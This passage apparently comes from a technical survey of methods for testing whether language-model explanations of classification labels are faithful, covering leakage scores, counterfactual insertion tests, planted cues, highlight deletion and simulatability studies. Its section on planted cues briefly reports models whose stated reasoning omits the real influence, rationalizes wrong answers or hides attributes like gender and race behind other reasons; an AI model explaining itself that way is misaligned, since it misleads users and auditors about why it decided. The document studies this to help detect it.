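REV has a more serious problem with classification, because the empty sentence can contain the label. For #5217, where the only labels are "flaky" and "not flaky", the empty sentence would be something like "This report describes a flaky test." If g′ gives "flaky" a probability of 0.99 from that sentence alone, even a perfect explanation can raise that probability by only 0.01.

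Jiang, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *RORA*, showed the effect on yes-or-no questions, such as whether Chuck Norris could ride a horse. They scored the relevant facts ("People can ride horses", for instance), the same facts with the answer added, and two texts with no facts at all:

| Text used as the explanation | LAS | REV | RORA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant facts | 0.024 | −0.038 | 0.115 |
| Facts plus the answer | Undefined | 0.145 | 0.119 |
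| Question and answer in one sentence | 0.131 | −0.005 | 0.043 |
| The answer alone | Undefined | 0.147 | 0.038 |

Scores are comparable only within a column. REV ranked the bare answer first and the facts last. LAS averages over two groups, explanations that leak the answer and explanations that don't, so it was undefined wherever every explanation leaked.

RORA first uses a small model to predict the label from the explanation alone. The words this model relies on most are probably leaking the label. Another model rewrites those words to suit each possible label. A final model then learns to predict the true label from all the versions, with a penalty for relying on whatever changes between them. The RORA score is how much higher this model's log-probability for the true label is than that of a model given only the question.

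RORA's scores for individual explanations had a correlation of 0.36 with human judgements, compared with 0.05 for REV. A correlation of 0.36 is still too weak for grading explanations one at a time, but it may be enough for comparing models over many cases. On multiple-choice questions, where the options change each time, REV also scored the real explanations well above the empty ones. It fails only when the set of labels is fixed, as it is in most classification tasks.

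### Why ratings miss it

These measures need a model trained for each task, and several later studies have a judge model rate the text instead. *Anchored Alignment for Self-Explanations Enhancement* (Villa-Arenas, Nizamoglu and colleagues, 2024) uses five criteria, including clarity and "depth of argumentation". The judge in *Are Rationales Necessary and Sufficient?* (2026) rates from 1 to 5 how much new knowledge an explanation provides beyond the claim it assesses. *Explaining is Harder Than Predicting Alone* (2026) has a separate scale for specificity. Explanations score higher on it for precise details about the case, whether or not those details also fit the other classes, so a symptom copied from the report could score well.

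Checking that an explanation agrees with its label doesn't catch explanations that say too little either. *SMARTER* (2025) reports that over 96% of its explanations logically supported their labels, but a circular explanation such as "the test is flaky because its results are unreliable" would also pass that check.

Human ratings have a similar weakness. Hase and colleagues collected 902 crowdworker ratings of explanations on a five-point scale. Whether an explanation leaked the answer predicted its rating better than whether it helped the observer. Explanations that leaked the answer were rated only slightly higher than those that didn't, at 2.58 against 2.44 on the common-sense questions and 3.21 against 3.02 on the sentence task. LAS had little relation to the ratings.

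People can notice when an explanation says too little if they are asked about it directly. Jiang and colleagues asked raters how much an explanation added beyond restating the question and answer, on a scale from −1 to 3. GPT-4's explanations averaged 2.69, while those from Flan-T5 Large, a much smaller model, averaged 0.39. Evaluators who have to rely on ratings should therefore ask how much new information an explanation adds rather than how good it is overall.

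### More confidence, no better decisions

High ratings also don't show that an explanation helps anyone make a decision. Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Quality Without Usefulness*, using forecasts of a household's weekly electricity use. A conventional statistical model made the forecasts, another method scored how much each input had contributed, and GPT-4o or DeepSeek-R1 turned those scores into prose, so these are not self-explanations. In an earlier study, explanations produced this way had scored between 4.0 and 4.8 out of 5 for quality.

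The same two language models then acted as non-expert readers, making 2,730 judgements across five experiments. In one experiment, they estimated each forecast's error by choosing one of four ranges. All the readers saw the data and the contribution scores. Some also saw the explanation for that week, and others saw one written for a different week. This control resembles a swap test, except that the reader doesn't know about the swap.

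| Text shown | Correct | Mean confidence (1–5) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.0% | 3.81 |
| Explanation of this forecast | 47.9% | 3.95 |
| Explanation of another forecast | 45.8% | 3.90 |

The differences in accuracy are small enough to be due to chance. Lukassen and colleagues conclude that the presence of text, not its content, raised confidence. The evidence for this conclusion is suggestive but weak. Confidence rose clearly with the right explanation (p = 0.002), while the rise with the wrong one just missed the usual threshold (p = 0.051), and the experiment could not distinguish the two increases. The results also don't show that the explanations were generic, because readers already had the numbers that the text described, and even a specific explanation would have told them little.

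Lukassen and colleagues got their clearest result by corrupting a forecasting model's inputs. They altered the records of past consumption so that it looked low in cold weeks and high in warm ones, then ran the model again. Language models acting as readers correctly flagged 30% of the resulting forecasts as unreliable when they saw no explanation, but only 15% when they saw one. On ordinary forecasts, explanations reduced false alarms from 5% to under 2%. The explanations made readers more trusting of all forecasts, which did harm when the forecast was bad. They had described the corrupted inputs as if they made sense. Whether people would react the same way is untested.

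### Inspecting how an explanation uses evidence

An evaluator can also look at how an explanation gets from the evidence to the label. Gupta, Wright and Rodríguez-Pérez (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Improving LLM-Based Issue Classification through Domain-Informed Analysis*, developed a template for this by reading explanations of 20 software issues. It has seven questions, paraphrased here:

| Question | Possible answers |
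|---|---|
| Does the model deal with disagreement from the project's maintainers? | Reasons it through; leaves it unexamined; no disagreement |
| Does it tie the rule it applies to evidence? | Yes; only asserts the rule; uses no rule |
| Do the reasoning and the response line up? | Aligned; compressed; reversed; partly self-corrected |
| Does it consider the other labels? | Both; one; neither |
| What does it do with contrary evidence? | Addresses it; dismisses it without support; ignores it; none present |
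| Does it reach the correct label and then abandon it? | Yes; no |
| In which direction does it reason? | Evidence first; conclusion first; recursive; reversed |

Six models sorted 428 issues from JavaScript projects into bugs caused by the project's own code, bugs caused by something outside it, and reports that weren't bugs. Each model was given three prompts per issue, which produced 7,704 explanations in total. The models chose the wrong category 24.3% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro then filled in the template for every explanation. It agreed with human coders on over 90% of the answers, but this was checked on only 20 explanations.

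Explanations of wrong labels started from the conclusion 40.8% of the time, compared with 5.4% for correct labels. Given the totals, about 71% of the conclusion-first explanations came with a wrong label, compared with 13% of the evidence-first ones. Asking whether an explanation starts from the conclusion is therefore useful for choosing which cases to review, although it would miss more than half of the errors.

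The models also mishandled contrary evidence more often when explaining wrong labels. They ignored it in 31.0% of those explanations and dismissed it without support in another 29.1%, compared with 5.7% and 1.1% for correct labels. Part of that gap arises because a correct label usually has less evidence against it. But when contrary evidence existed, the models still mishandled it in about 63% of explanations of wrong labels and 19% of explanations of correct ones.

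Considering more labels was not a reliable sign of care. When models labelled a report that wasn't a bug as a bug in the project's own code, they had considered one alternative label in 33.5% of cases, compared with 9.0% when they labelled such reports correctly.

Evaluators need the correct label to answer the question about abandoning it, so those without the label have to skip that question. Knowing the label may also make it easier to find contrary evidence when the model was wrong, so it is safer to hide it from evaluators while they answer the other six questions.

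### Longer is not more specific

A model can make a superficial explanation look thorough by making it longer. Here is an invented example: "The test shows non-deterministic behavior. Flaky tests can arise from timing, shared state or randomness, and they undermine trust in a test suite. The pattern of intermittent failures in this report is consistent with flakiness." This explanation is more than twice as long as the symptom explanation, but every sentence would fit any other flaky test. Judge models are known to favor longer answers, so Lukassen and colleagues capped their explanations at 200 words.

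A simple remedy is to run the swap test on single sentences, delete those that fit every case, and see what remains. Another is to count concrete details per word. *Do Chess Explanations Reflect Model Decisions?* (2026) scores explanations of chess moves this way:

specificity = (2S + 1.5M + 1.5C + T + 1.5L − G) / W

S counts the squares named, M the moves mentioned, C the conditional phrases and T the tactical terms. L is the length of the longest sequence of moves, G counts stock phrases such as "improve the position", and W is the number of words. Llama 3.1 8B wrote 147 words on average and GPT-4.1 Mini wrote 103, but their scores were almost the same, at 0.239 and 0.242.

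Because the score is per word, the longer explanations did contain more concrete detail in total, but that did not make them better. GPT-4.1 Mini chose legal moves 51% of the time and Llama only 4%, so most of the squares and tactics Llama mentioned accompanied an illegal move.

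## Changing the input to see whether the stated reason decided the label

Suppose again that the title of issue #5217 contains the word "flaky", and that the model answers "flaky" and gives the missing seed as its reason. The explanation alone doesn't show whether the model relied on the title or the missing seed. An evaluator can find out with a counterfactual test, which changes part of the input to see whether the label changes and whether the explanation accounts for the change. The evaluator deletes the word from the title and asks for a new label, then restores the title, adds `seed=4200` to both calls, and asks again. If the label changes only when the title does, the model relied on the title, and the explanation is wrong about the model's reason even though the seed really was missing.

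### Inserting a word

Atanasova, Camburu and colleagues (2023), in *Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations*, turned the idea into an automatic procedure:

1. Give the model a case and record its label.
2. Insert a word, or a few words in a row, and ask again for a label and an explanation.
3. If the label has changed, search the new explanation for the inserted text. If none of it appears, count the explanation as unfaithful.

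In one of their cases, the model had to say whether a first sentence implies a second, contradicts it or leaves it open. The first sentence described a man in a black suit playing in an orchestra, and the second was "A tall person in a suit." The model answered that the first leaves the second open, and explained that not all men are tall. When the second sentence became "A tall person in a blue suit", the model switched to "contradiction", which is reasonable because the man's suit is black. But its explanation was "A man is not a tall person", which doesn't mention the color.

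They made 32 attempts per case. In 16 they inserted random adjectives and adverbs from a dictionary, and in the other 16 they inserted words suggested by a second language model trained to find insertions that would change the label. In 31% to 59% of cases, depending on the dataset and the training setup, at least one insertion changed the label without appearing in the explanation. A single such failure was enough to count a case, and more attempts would have found more failures, so these figures don't measure the share of explanations that are unfaithful. The explanations came from T5-base, which is tiny by current standards.

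Atanasova and colleagues ran a second test that builds a new input from the explanation. On one task, the model had to pick which of two sentences defies common sense. It correctly picked "He went to a lawyer to cure his sickness" over a sentence about visiting a doctor, and explained that "Lawyers do not treat people." They then replaced the sentence about the doctor with this explanation. If the model had relied on that fact, it should still have rejected the sentence about the lawyer, but it rejected "Lawyers do not treat people" instead. Between 23% and 40% of explanations on this task failed this test. The method needs a hand-written rule for turning explanations into inputs, and they couldn't find one for their set of multiple-choice questions.

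### An explanation that mentions everything

The insertion test penalizes only explanations that omit the inserted word. A model can therefore always pass by copying the whole input into its explanation, even though this doesn't show which word affected the label.

Siegel, Camburu and colleagues (2024), in *The Probabilities Also Matter*, closed this loophole by also counting the insertions that made little difference. A faithful explanation should mention influential words more often than words without influence. Their correlational counterfactual test measures the correlation between two quantities. One is whether the explanation mentions the inserted word, scored 1 or 0. The other is how far the insertion moved the model's probabilities for the labels:

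impact = ½ Σ |p(y after) − p(y before)|, summed over all labels y

The probabilities matter because the label can change when they barely move. In one example, a model had to choose the absurd sentence from "the cow eats the bike" and "the cow eats the grass". It gave the bike sentence a probability of 50.2%. Calling the second cow "fantastical" moved the probabilities by only 0.018 but changed the answer. In another pair, adding "Malaysian" before "vegetables" moved them by 0.18, ten times as much, but didn't change the answer.

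Many commercial models don't reveal these probabilities. Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2025), in *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale*, therefore replaced the impact with a plain yes or no: did the label change? The correlation between two yes-or-no quantities is called phi. Here are invented results for 200 insertions:

| | Word mentioned | Word not mentioned |
|---|---|---|
| Label changed | 20 | 20 |
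| Label unchanged | 40 | 120 |

The original test uses only the top row, where the explanations mention half of the words. Phi uses all four cells. If a and b are the counts in the top row and c and d those in the bottom row,

φ = (ad − bc) / √((a + b)(c + d)(a + c)(b + d))

which gives (20 × 120 − 20 × 40) / √(40 × 160 × 60 × 140), or about 0.22. A phi of 1 would mean that the explanations mention a word exactly when it changes the label, and 0 that there is no relation. These explanations mention 50% of the words that changed the label and 25% of those that didn't, so they are informative, but only weakly.

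Suppose a wordier model mentions 90% of the inserted words regardless of their effect. The four counts become 36, 4, 144 and 16. This model scores 90% on the original test, far better than the first model, but its phi is zero.

Across Siegel and colleagues' experiments, phi explained 92% of the variation in the correlational score, while the original test explained 9%. An evaluator who can't see a model's probabilities therefore loses little by using phi.

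Both versions still depend on what counts as a mention. The software looks for the inserted word or another form with the same stem, so it misses synonyms. It also accepts "this word is irrelevant" as a mention. In one case, a model had to pick the absurd sentence from a pair, one about an accident victim "rushed to the library" and the other about a victim rushed to the hospital. Adding "ecumenic" before "hospital" changed its choice from the library sentence to the hospital sentence. The explanation defined "ecumenic" but then argued that a library doesn't fit the context, which supports the model's original choice. The software still counts this as a mention because the word appears. Siegel and colleagues tried using language models to judge mentions instead, but early results suggested that this would introduce other errors. Evaluators should read a sample of the mentions themselves.

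### Short explanations and large models

Siegel and colleagues applied these measures to 75 models, including open models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They used 20,000 insertions for each of three common-sense and sentence-comparison datasets, and asked the instruction-following models for explanations of different lengths, from "very concise" to "very comprehensive".

Concise explanations from Qwen 2.5 72B scored higher than comprehensive ones on both correlational measures. Much of the difference comes from how the measures are calculated, so it is a weaker reason to prefer short explanations than it appears. On the absurd-sentence task, only 1.4% of the insertions changed this model's label, so needless mentions lower the correlation far more than omissions do.

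An invented example shows how much this matters. A model writes in two styles, and its explanations mention the following shares of the inserted words:

| Style | Words that changed the label | Other words | Phi if 1.4% of insertions change the label | Phi if 50% do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | 40% | 10% | 0.12 | 0.35 |
| Comprehensive | 80% | 40% | 0.10 | 0.41 |

The choice of insertions determines which style ranks higher. The concise style ranks higher when label changes are rare and lower when they are common, even though the explanations behave the same way in both columns.

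For this reason, Siegel and colleagues proposed another score, F-AUROC. They plot the share of label-changing words that the explanations mention against the share of other words mentioned, with one point for each length instruction, and take the area under the line joining the outermost points. The score runs from 0.5, for explanations that carry no information about which words mattered, to 1, and doesn't depend on how often labels change. The two invented styles together would score 0.74. Anyone who reports phi instead should keep explanation length constant and also report both mention rates.

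Within each family, larger models scored higher on F-AUROC, and all the measures rose with task accuracy. Training models to follow instructions let users control the length of explanations, but it didn't clearly improve the trade-off between mentioning what mattered and leaving out what didn't.

The trend is encouraging, but as Siegel and colleagues note, it may not mean that the explanations describe how the models decide. On common-sense questions, the reason a person would find most plausible is often also the best way to reach the answer, so a capable model that had learned only to imitate human explanations would appear faithful. To tell imitation from faithfulness, an evaluator needs cases where the model's real reason is one that a plausible explanation would leave out.

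### Planting a cue

An evaluator can create such cases by planting a cue in the prompt that points to a particular label but is not a good reason for choosing it, then looking at the cases where the model follows the cue. Turpin, Michael and colleagues made this design well known with *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). In one version, they reordered the options in the prompt's worked examples so that the correct answer was always (A). According to Patil's summary in *Support-Contra Asymmetry in LLM Explanations* (2025), the models' written reasoning could omit the cue's influence and rationalize a wrong answer. The false hint in the triangle problem that Barez and colleagues describe is the same kind of cue.

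For flaky tests, an evaluator might take 100 reports about reliable tests and add the sentence "I suspect this one is flaky, but I'd like your view." Suppose the model labelled 90 of the original reports "not flaky" but switches 30 of those to "flaky" when the sentence is added. If six of the 30 explanations mention the user's suspicion and 24 cite timing or shared state, 80% of them omit the cue's influence. Some labels might have changed anyway, so the evaluator should also test a copy of each report with a neutral sentence of similar length, such as "I read this one yesterday, and I'd like your view." Only the switches beyond the number in the neutral copies should be attributed to the cue.

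This design gives stronger evidence than inserting random adjectives because the evaluator knows what the explanation should disclose, and disclosing it would make the explanation less convincing. It can still only expose a failure, because a model that admits to following the suggestion may have left out other reasons.

More recent work looks for naturally occurring cues. Siegel and colleagues describe a study of eight leading models that made decisions about hiring, loans and university admissions. It compared pairs of applications that differed in one attribute and found several attributes that affected the decision without appearing in the explanation. These included familiar ones, such as gender, race and religion, and new ones, such as fluency in Spanish and the formality of the applicant's writing. So the problem extends beyond artificial hints to decisions where an auditor would most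 want the real reason. The results also limit how much to expect from the size trend, since capable models still left out influences that people would object to.

### Deleting the highlighted words

When a model highlights certain words as its reasons, an evaluator can test the explanation more directly by masking those words and measuring how far the model's confidence in its label falls. Suppose a model labels a film review "negative" with 95% confidence, rather than "positive", and highlights "boring". If masking "boring" lowers that confidence to 60%, while masking an ordinary word such as "film" lowers it only to 94%, the highlight identifies a word the model used.

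Brandl and Eberle (2024), in *A Systematic Comparison between Extractive Self-Explanations and Human Rationales in Text Classification*, tested four open models of 7 to 12 billion parameters, from the Gemma, Llama, Qwen and Mistral families. They first measured how well the models' highlights agreed with those of human annotators on three tasks:

| Task | Average length in tokens | Kappa, model against human |
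|---|---|---|
| Judging whether a film review is positive | 21 | Mostly 0.4–0.6 |
| Finding signs of forced labour in news articles | 945 | 0.12–0.48 |
| Checking claims about climate change | 200 | 0.12–0.24 |

The film reviews were in English, Danish and Italian. Agreement was lower for Mistral in Danish and Italian (0.32 and 0.31) and for Gemma in Danish (0.33), although both models classified the translated reviews almost perfectly. On the news articles, agreement depended on what the model had to detect. Kappa reached 0.48 for excessive overtime, which has obvious keywords such as "hours", but never exceeded 0.17 for abuse of a worker's vulnerability.

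These figures measure plausibility. A low kappa may mean only that the task allows several reasonable selections. On the climate claims, for example, the kappa between pairs of human annotators was just 0.36.

To test faithfulness, Brandl and Eberle masked the highlighted words a few at a time in the film reviews and news articles. They compared the models' highlights with the annotators' and with two attribution methods, which score each token using the model's internal computation. Gradient × input multiplies a token's internal representation by the output's sensitivity to it. Layer-wise relevance propagation distributes credit for the output backward through the network to the tokens.

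The models' own highlights produced the steepest early fall in confidence, especially within the first 5% to 10% of the text. They were at least as effective as the human highlights overall. So the models could highlight words that affected their answers, which many free-text explanations fail to do in the insertion tests.

The comparison with the attribution methods favors the model's highlights. These come without an order, so Brandl and Eberle ranked the words by how much masking each one reduced confidence, then masked the most influential first. This order produced the steepest fall, and the sharp drop disappeared when they masked the same highlights in random order. The attribution methods had to supply their own order. The comparison with human highlights is fair, because Brandl and Eberle ranked those by measured effect too. The experiment shows that a model's selection contains influential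 words, but not that the model can identify which of them matter most.

In the news articles, annotators highlighted descriptions of people's experiences, the models tended to highlight figures, places and procedures, and the attribution methods often marked news agencies' names, dates or the hidden marker that opens the input. A model needs that marker to process text, so a high score for it may be accurate, but the reader learns nothing about forced labour from that score.

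Brandl and Eberle asked for highlights of news articles and film reviews only after a correct answer, so their results provide little evidence about explanations of wrong labels. Deletion also can't test a reason that cites something missing from the input, such as the missing seed in issue #5217. An evaluator has to add the missing information instead.

### Agreement with a simple classifier

Patil did examine wrong labels, using a second classifier to decide which words counted as evidence. The study took explanations that DeepSeek-R1 wrote for more than 100,000 texts from three datasets. For each dataset, Patil also trained simple classifiers that give every word or two-word phrase a weight for each label and add up the weights. Such a classifier shows openly which words support its label and which count against it. Patil then checked how many of the five strongest words of each kind appeared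 in DeepSeek-R1's explanation. With logistic regression as the simple classifier, the averages were:

| Dataset | Supporting words mentioned, label right / wrong | Contradicting words mentioned, label right / wrong |
|---|---|---|
| WikiOntology (kinds of entity) | 51.5% / 30.2% | 12.0% / 21.1% |
| AG News (news topics) | 53.4% / 47.2% | 15.4% / 24.7% |
| IMDB (film reviews) | 27.7% / 21.2% | 13.0% / 19.8% |

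When DeepSeek-R1 was right, its explanations mentioned more supporting words and fewer contradicting ones. Patil calls this the support-contra asymmetry. It also appeared with a different kind of simple classifier and with three or seven words instead of five.

The pattern is consistent, but it is weak evidence about how DeepSeek-R1 chose its labels. The word weights come from another model, which may have reached the same label by a different route. Words such as "goal" and "league" are typical of sports news, so almost any explanation of why an article is about sport will contain some of them. A different model given only the article and the label would probably mention them too.

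The scoring may even produce part of the asymmetry, because Patil ranked the words by their contribution to the label that the *simple classifier* chose. Suppose this classifier correctly labels an article "business" while DeepSeek-R1 wrongly answers "sport". A faithful explanation of the wrong answer would cite the sporting words, which the score counts as contradicting evidence. Such cases would add to the asymmetry only because the two classifiers disagreed.

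Patil states that the measure concerns agreement with outside evidence rather than faithfulness, but partly tested faithfulness by deleting words from the AG News articles. DeepSeek-R1's accuracy was 85.4% with random words removed, 84.8% with the supporting words removed and 87.7% with the contradicting words removed. The contradicting words evidently affected the model. Compared with random removal, removing the supporting words changed 276 labels from right to wrong and 230 from wrong to right, so their net effect was small. The check also doesn't show that explanations mention a word in the cases where it mattered. An evaluator could find that out by turning the study into a phi test, recording for each article whether deleting the word changed the label and whether the original explanation had cited it.

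### Unnatural inputs, interacting causes and chance

Every test in this family compares one of a model's outputs with another. Parcalabescu and Frank, whom Patil cites, argue that many of these tests therefore measure self-consistency rather than faithfulness. An evaluator who accepts the method still has to rule out three other, more ordinary problems.

Inserted words often make no sense in context. Siegel and colleagues chose words at random and got sentences such as "I timorously drink water". The label may then change because the sentence is odd, in which case it isn't useful to treat an explanation that omits the word as concealing a reason. On the absurd-sentence task, an odd insertion can also make both sentences absurd, leaving no right answer. The warning sign is that labels change about as often for irrelevant words as for relevant ones.

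Filtering out unnatural edits helps. Siegel and colleagues had a language model rank the edited sentences for naturalness and kept only the top 5%, because the top 20% still included many bad ones. *Self-Critique and Refinement for Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2025) used a GPT model to write 20 insertions per case, with instructions and checks meant to keep them coherent. Evaluators can also control for strangeness directly by inserting an equally unusual but irrelevant word at the same place. If that word changes the label just as often, they have measured the model's reaction to strange text.

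Causes can also hide one another. Return to issue #5217 and suppose that the model responds to the four possible versions of the report like this:

| | Seed missing | Seed added |
|---|---|---|
| "Flaky" in the title | Flaky | Flaky |
| Neutral title | Flaky | Not flaky |

Neither edit to the original report changes the label by itself, so someone who tests one change at a time would wrongly conclude that neither the title nor the seed mattered. Either one was enough to produce the label without the other. An explanation that cites only the seed is therefore incomplete but not false. The control is to make the edits separately and then together, at least for the few causes that seem most likely.

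Changing one part of a text can also change how the rest affects the label. When Brandl and Eberle masked highlights in the long news articles, the models' confidence fell and then partly recovered as more words were masked. They suggest that removing an influential phrase changes the meaning of the remaining evidence. An inserted word may likewise lead a model to base its label on another part of the text. Atanasova and colleagues assume that this is rare and argue that the explanation should still mention the inserted word, because adding it changed the label. Replacing the word with a synonym is an easy way to check whether its meaning was responsible.

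Finally, a model may give different labels to the same input on different runs. If rerunning an unchanged report changes the label 5% of the time, then about ten of the 40 label changes in the table of 200 insertions would have happened without any insertion. Explanations in those cases are right to leave out the inserted word, but the test counts them as unfaithful. Siegel and colleagues set the temperature to zero so that the model always chose its most probable next token. If a model doesn't offer that setting, the evaluator can run the original and the edited input ten times each. A shift from ten "flaky" answers to two is good evidence that the edit mattered, while a shift from six to four could easily be chance.

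Chance also affects the total score. Twenty insertions into the same case tend to succeed or fail together, so they provide less evidence than insertions into 20 separate cases. Siegel and colleagues therefore calculated their margins of error by repeatedly resampling whole cases, each with all its insertions. This precaution is even more important in a smaller evaluation.

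## Testing whether an explanation predicts the model's other labels

A counterfactual test shows whether an explanation accounts for a particular edit. If the explanation describes how the model decides, it should also help a reader predict the model's labels on other, similar cases. Researchers call this simulatability. They measure it by having a predictor, usually another language model, guess the tested model's answers.

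### Guessing with and without the explanation

1. Give the model a case and record its label and explanation.
2. Choose a related input, which resembles the first case but differs in some respect, and record the model's label for that too.
3. Show the predictor both inputs and the first label, and ask it to guess the second label.
4. Add the explanation and ask again.
5. Repeat this for many pairs. The gain is the share of correct guesses with the explanation minus the share without it.

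Suppose a model labels issue #5217 "flaky" and gives the seed explanation. The related input is a copy of the report in which both calls to `random_circuit` have a fixed seed. From the first label alone, the predictor may well guess "flaky" again, because so little has changed. After reading the explanation, the predictor should guess "not flaky". If the model answers "not flaky", the explanation helped. But if the model relied on the word "flaky" in the title, which both versions contain, it will answer "flaky" again, and the explanation will have turned a correct guess into a wrong one.

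The leakage-adjusted score of Hase and colleagues also uses a predictor, but it guesses the label of the same input that the explanation is about. Having the predictor guess the label of a different input makes it harder for an explanation to succeed by giving the answer away. It also avoids a weakness of the insertion tests, which rely on software to decide whether an explanation "mentions" a word.

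### Eighteen models and 7,000 pairs

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* applied this procedure to 18 models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families. Six of its seven datasets are tables, and the researchers turned each row into a short description with a yes-or-no question. The questions were whether a patient has heart disease, whether a patient has diabetes, whether breast cancer returned, whether an employee will soon leave, whether someone earned over $50,000 a year, and whether a bank customer opened a term deposit. In the seventh, Moral Machines, the model chooses which of two groups a self-driving car with failed brakes should hit.

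For the six tables, the related inputs were other rows of the same table that differed from the original row in at most two features. The researchers ensured that each row's neighbors included rows with different correct answers. Using real rows avoids impossible cases. When the researchers tried an earlier method that changes one feature at a time, it produced a cancer patient in her thirties who had gone through menopause at 40 or later. They sampled 1,000 pairs from each dataset.

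The five predictors were gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-32B, Gemma 3 27B, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash. The study instructed them to predict the other model's judgement even where they disagreed with it, and averaged their results.

A gain of nine points means more when there are few errors left to remove, so the study also reports a normalised gain. If A₀ is the predictors' accuracy without the explanation and A₁ their accuracy with it,

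normalised gain = (A₁ − A₀) / (1 − A₀)

If accuracy rises from 70% to 79%, the normalised gain is 0.09/0.30, or 30%, meaning that the explanations removed a net 30% of the errors. The same nine-point rise from 85% would give 60%. A score of 100% means perfect prediction, and a negative score means the explanations made the guesses worse.

Here are the smallest and largest models of each family, along with Gemma 3 4B, which had the highest score:

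| Model | Correct without explanation | Correct with explanation | Gain (points) | Normalised gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7% | 69.5% | 3.8 | 11.0% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 71.2% | 81.4% | 10.3 | 35.6% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 63.8% | 70.1% | 6.3 | 17.5% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 70.4% | 81.2% | 10.8 | 36.5% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 71.0% | 81.1% | 10.1 | 34.9% |
| GPT-5 nano | 69.5% | 79.5% | 10.0 | 32.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5% | 82.1% | 9.6 | 34.7% |
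| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 72.0% | 79.5% | 7.5 | 26.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0% | 81.4% | 7.4 | 28.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 74.6% | 82.4% | 7.8 | 30.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.6% | 79.7% | 8.1 | 28.4% |

All 18 models had a positive gain, ranging from 3.8 to 10.8 points, or 11.0% to 36.5% when normalised. Size mattered mainly among the small models. The normalised gain rose with each increase in size in the Qwen 3 family, but in the Gemma 3 family it rose sharply from 1 to 4 billion parameters and then levelled off. The commercial models showed no clear trend. More reasoning time made no difference to the gain for GPT-5.2 and raised it slightly for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

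The normalised gain varied widely between tasks. Across all the models, it was 42.8% on the diabetes questions but only 6.0% on Moral Machines. Gemma 3 12B scored −30.4% on Moral Machines, which means its explanations made predictions of its moral choices less accurate.

A high gain doesn't mean that the labels or the stated causes are correct. Gemma 3 4B had the highest normalised gain but averaged only 52.6% accuracy on the six datasets with known answers. Its explanations helped predictors anticipate its mistakes.

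### The gain depends on the predictor

Explanations raised accuracy by 11.9 points with Qwen3-32B as the predictor, but by only 4.8 points with Gemini 3 Flash, which was more accurate without them. The gap is smaller after normalisation, with gains of about 34% and 23% respectively.

Without an explanation, the predictors expected the label to change too often, and correcting this accounts for part of the gain. When the model kept its label, Qwen3-32B wrongly predicted a change 38.8% of the time without an explanation and 20.4% of the time with one. The researchers count this in the explanations' favor, but any text that makes the first label sound well founded might have a similar effect.

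Evaluators can compare the predictor with a rule that always repeats the first label. Suppose a model keeps its label in 80 of 100 pairs, so the rule is right 80% of the time. A predictor whose accuracy rises from 70% to 79% after reading the explanations still does worse than the rule, which an evaluator who reported only the nine-point gain would miss.

*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) also found that weaker predictors gain more from explanations. The study used yes-or-no questions that require background knowledge, such as whether Aristotle used a laptop. Explanations raised accuracy by about 30 points for the weaker of two judge models and by about 15 for the stronger.

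Explanations helped people far less than they helped model predictors. Hong and Roth had 28 volunteers predict GPT-4's answers to follow-up questions. The explanations raised their accuracy from 61.4% to 63.4%, a difference that could be due to chance, while their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5. The effect also depended on how the follow-up questions were produced. Accuracy rose by six points on questions that added a relevant fact to the original, but fell by two on those written by GPT-3.5. Results from model predictors are therefore weak evidence of how much an explanation will help a person, and an evaluator can raise or lower the gain through the choice of related inputs.

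### Facts about the task or facts about the model?

An explanation can improve predictions without revealing anything about the model that wrote it. For example, if an explanation states that chest pain during exercise is a strong sign of heart disease, a predictor that didn't know this will be better able to predict any competent model's labels.

The usual control is to replace the explanation with one from another model that chose the same label. The replacement conveys similar facts about the task, but its writer had no access to the first model's workings. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* ran this control on the top three models of each family, taking the replacements from other families. The last column, calculated from the other two, gives the share of the gain that survived the swap:

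| Family explained | Normalised gain, own explanation | Normalised gain, another model's explanation | Share surviving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 91% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 95% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 88% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 93% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 92% |

The models' own explanations led to better predictions in every family, by more than chance would explain. For example, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would leave soon. GPT-5.2 stressed that she had been at the company for less than three years, while Sonnet stressed her low pay and junior post given her age and education. In a related case, the employee had been there longer and had a higher degree. GPT-5.2 switched to "will stay", while Sonnet still predicted that the employee would leave. All five predictors guessed both models' answers correctly when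 given each model's own explanation, and got both wrong when the explanations were swapped.

Such cases are the exception, since about nine-tenths of the gain remained after the swap. Some of that share may still reflect how the model decides rather than task knowledge. Two models trained on similar text may weigh a patient's symptoms in the same way, and an explanation from either would then be accurate for both. The control shows that at least about a tenth of the gain is specific to the model, but not how much of the rest comes from task knowledge.

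Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, ran a similar control on questions about Wikipedia passages. When the predictor saw the reasoning Llama-3-8B wrote before answering one question, its exact matches with Llama's answers to another question about the same passage rose by 24.0 points. When it used Llama's reasoning to guess other models' answers, the average gain was 18.2 points. They conclude that most of the benefit comes from information about the task.

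In one of their examples, the second question asked when the "Office of Eastern Medicine" was founded. The predictor first guessed that the model would say 1890. Given the model's reasoning that the passage mentions only an Office of Western Medicine, the predictor correctly guessed that the model would give no answer. The fact that helped was about the passage, so it would help to predict any careful reader's answer.

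In the two studies, reasoning written before the answer gave gains of 18 to 24 points on the Wikipedia passages, compared with 3 to 4 for short explanations written afterwards. On the background-knowledge questions, the two kinds did about equally well. This is probably because longer reasoning is more likely to include something relevant to the second question when both questions concern the same passage.

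### Does the model know something that others don't?

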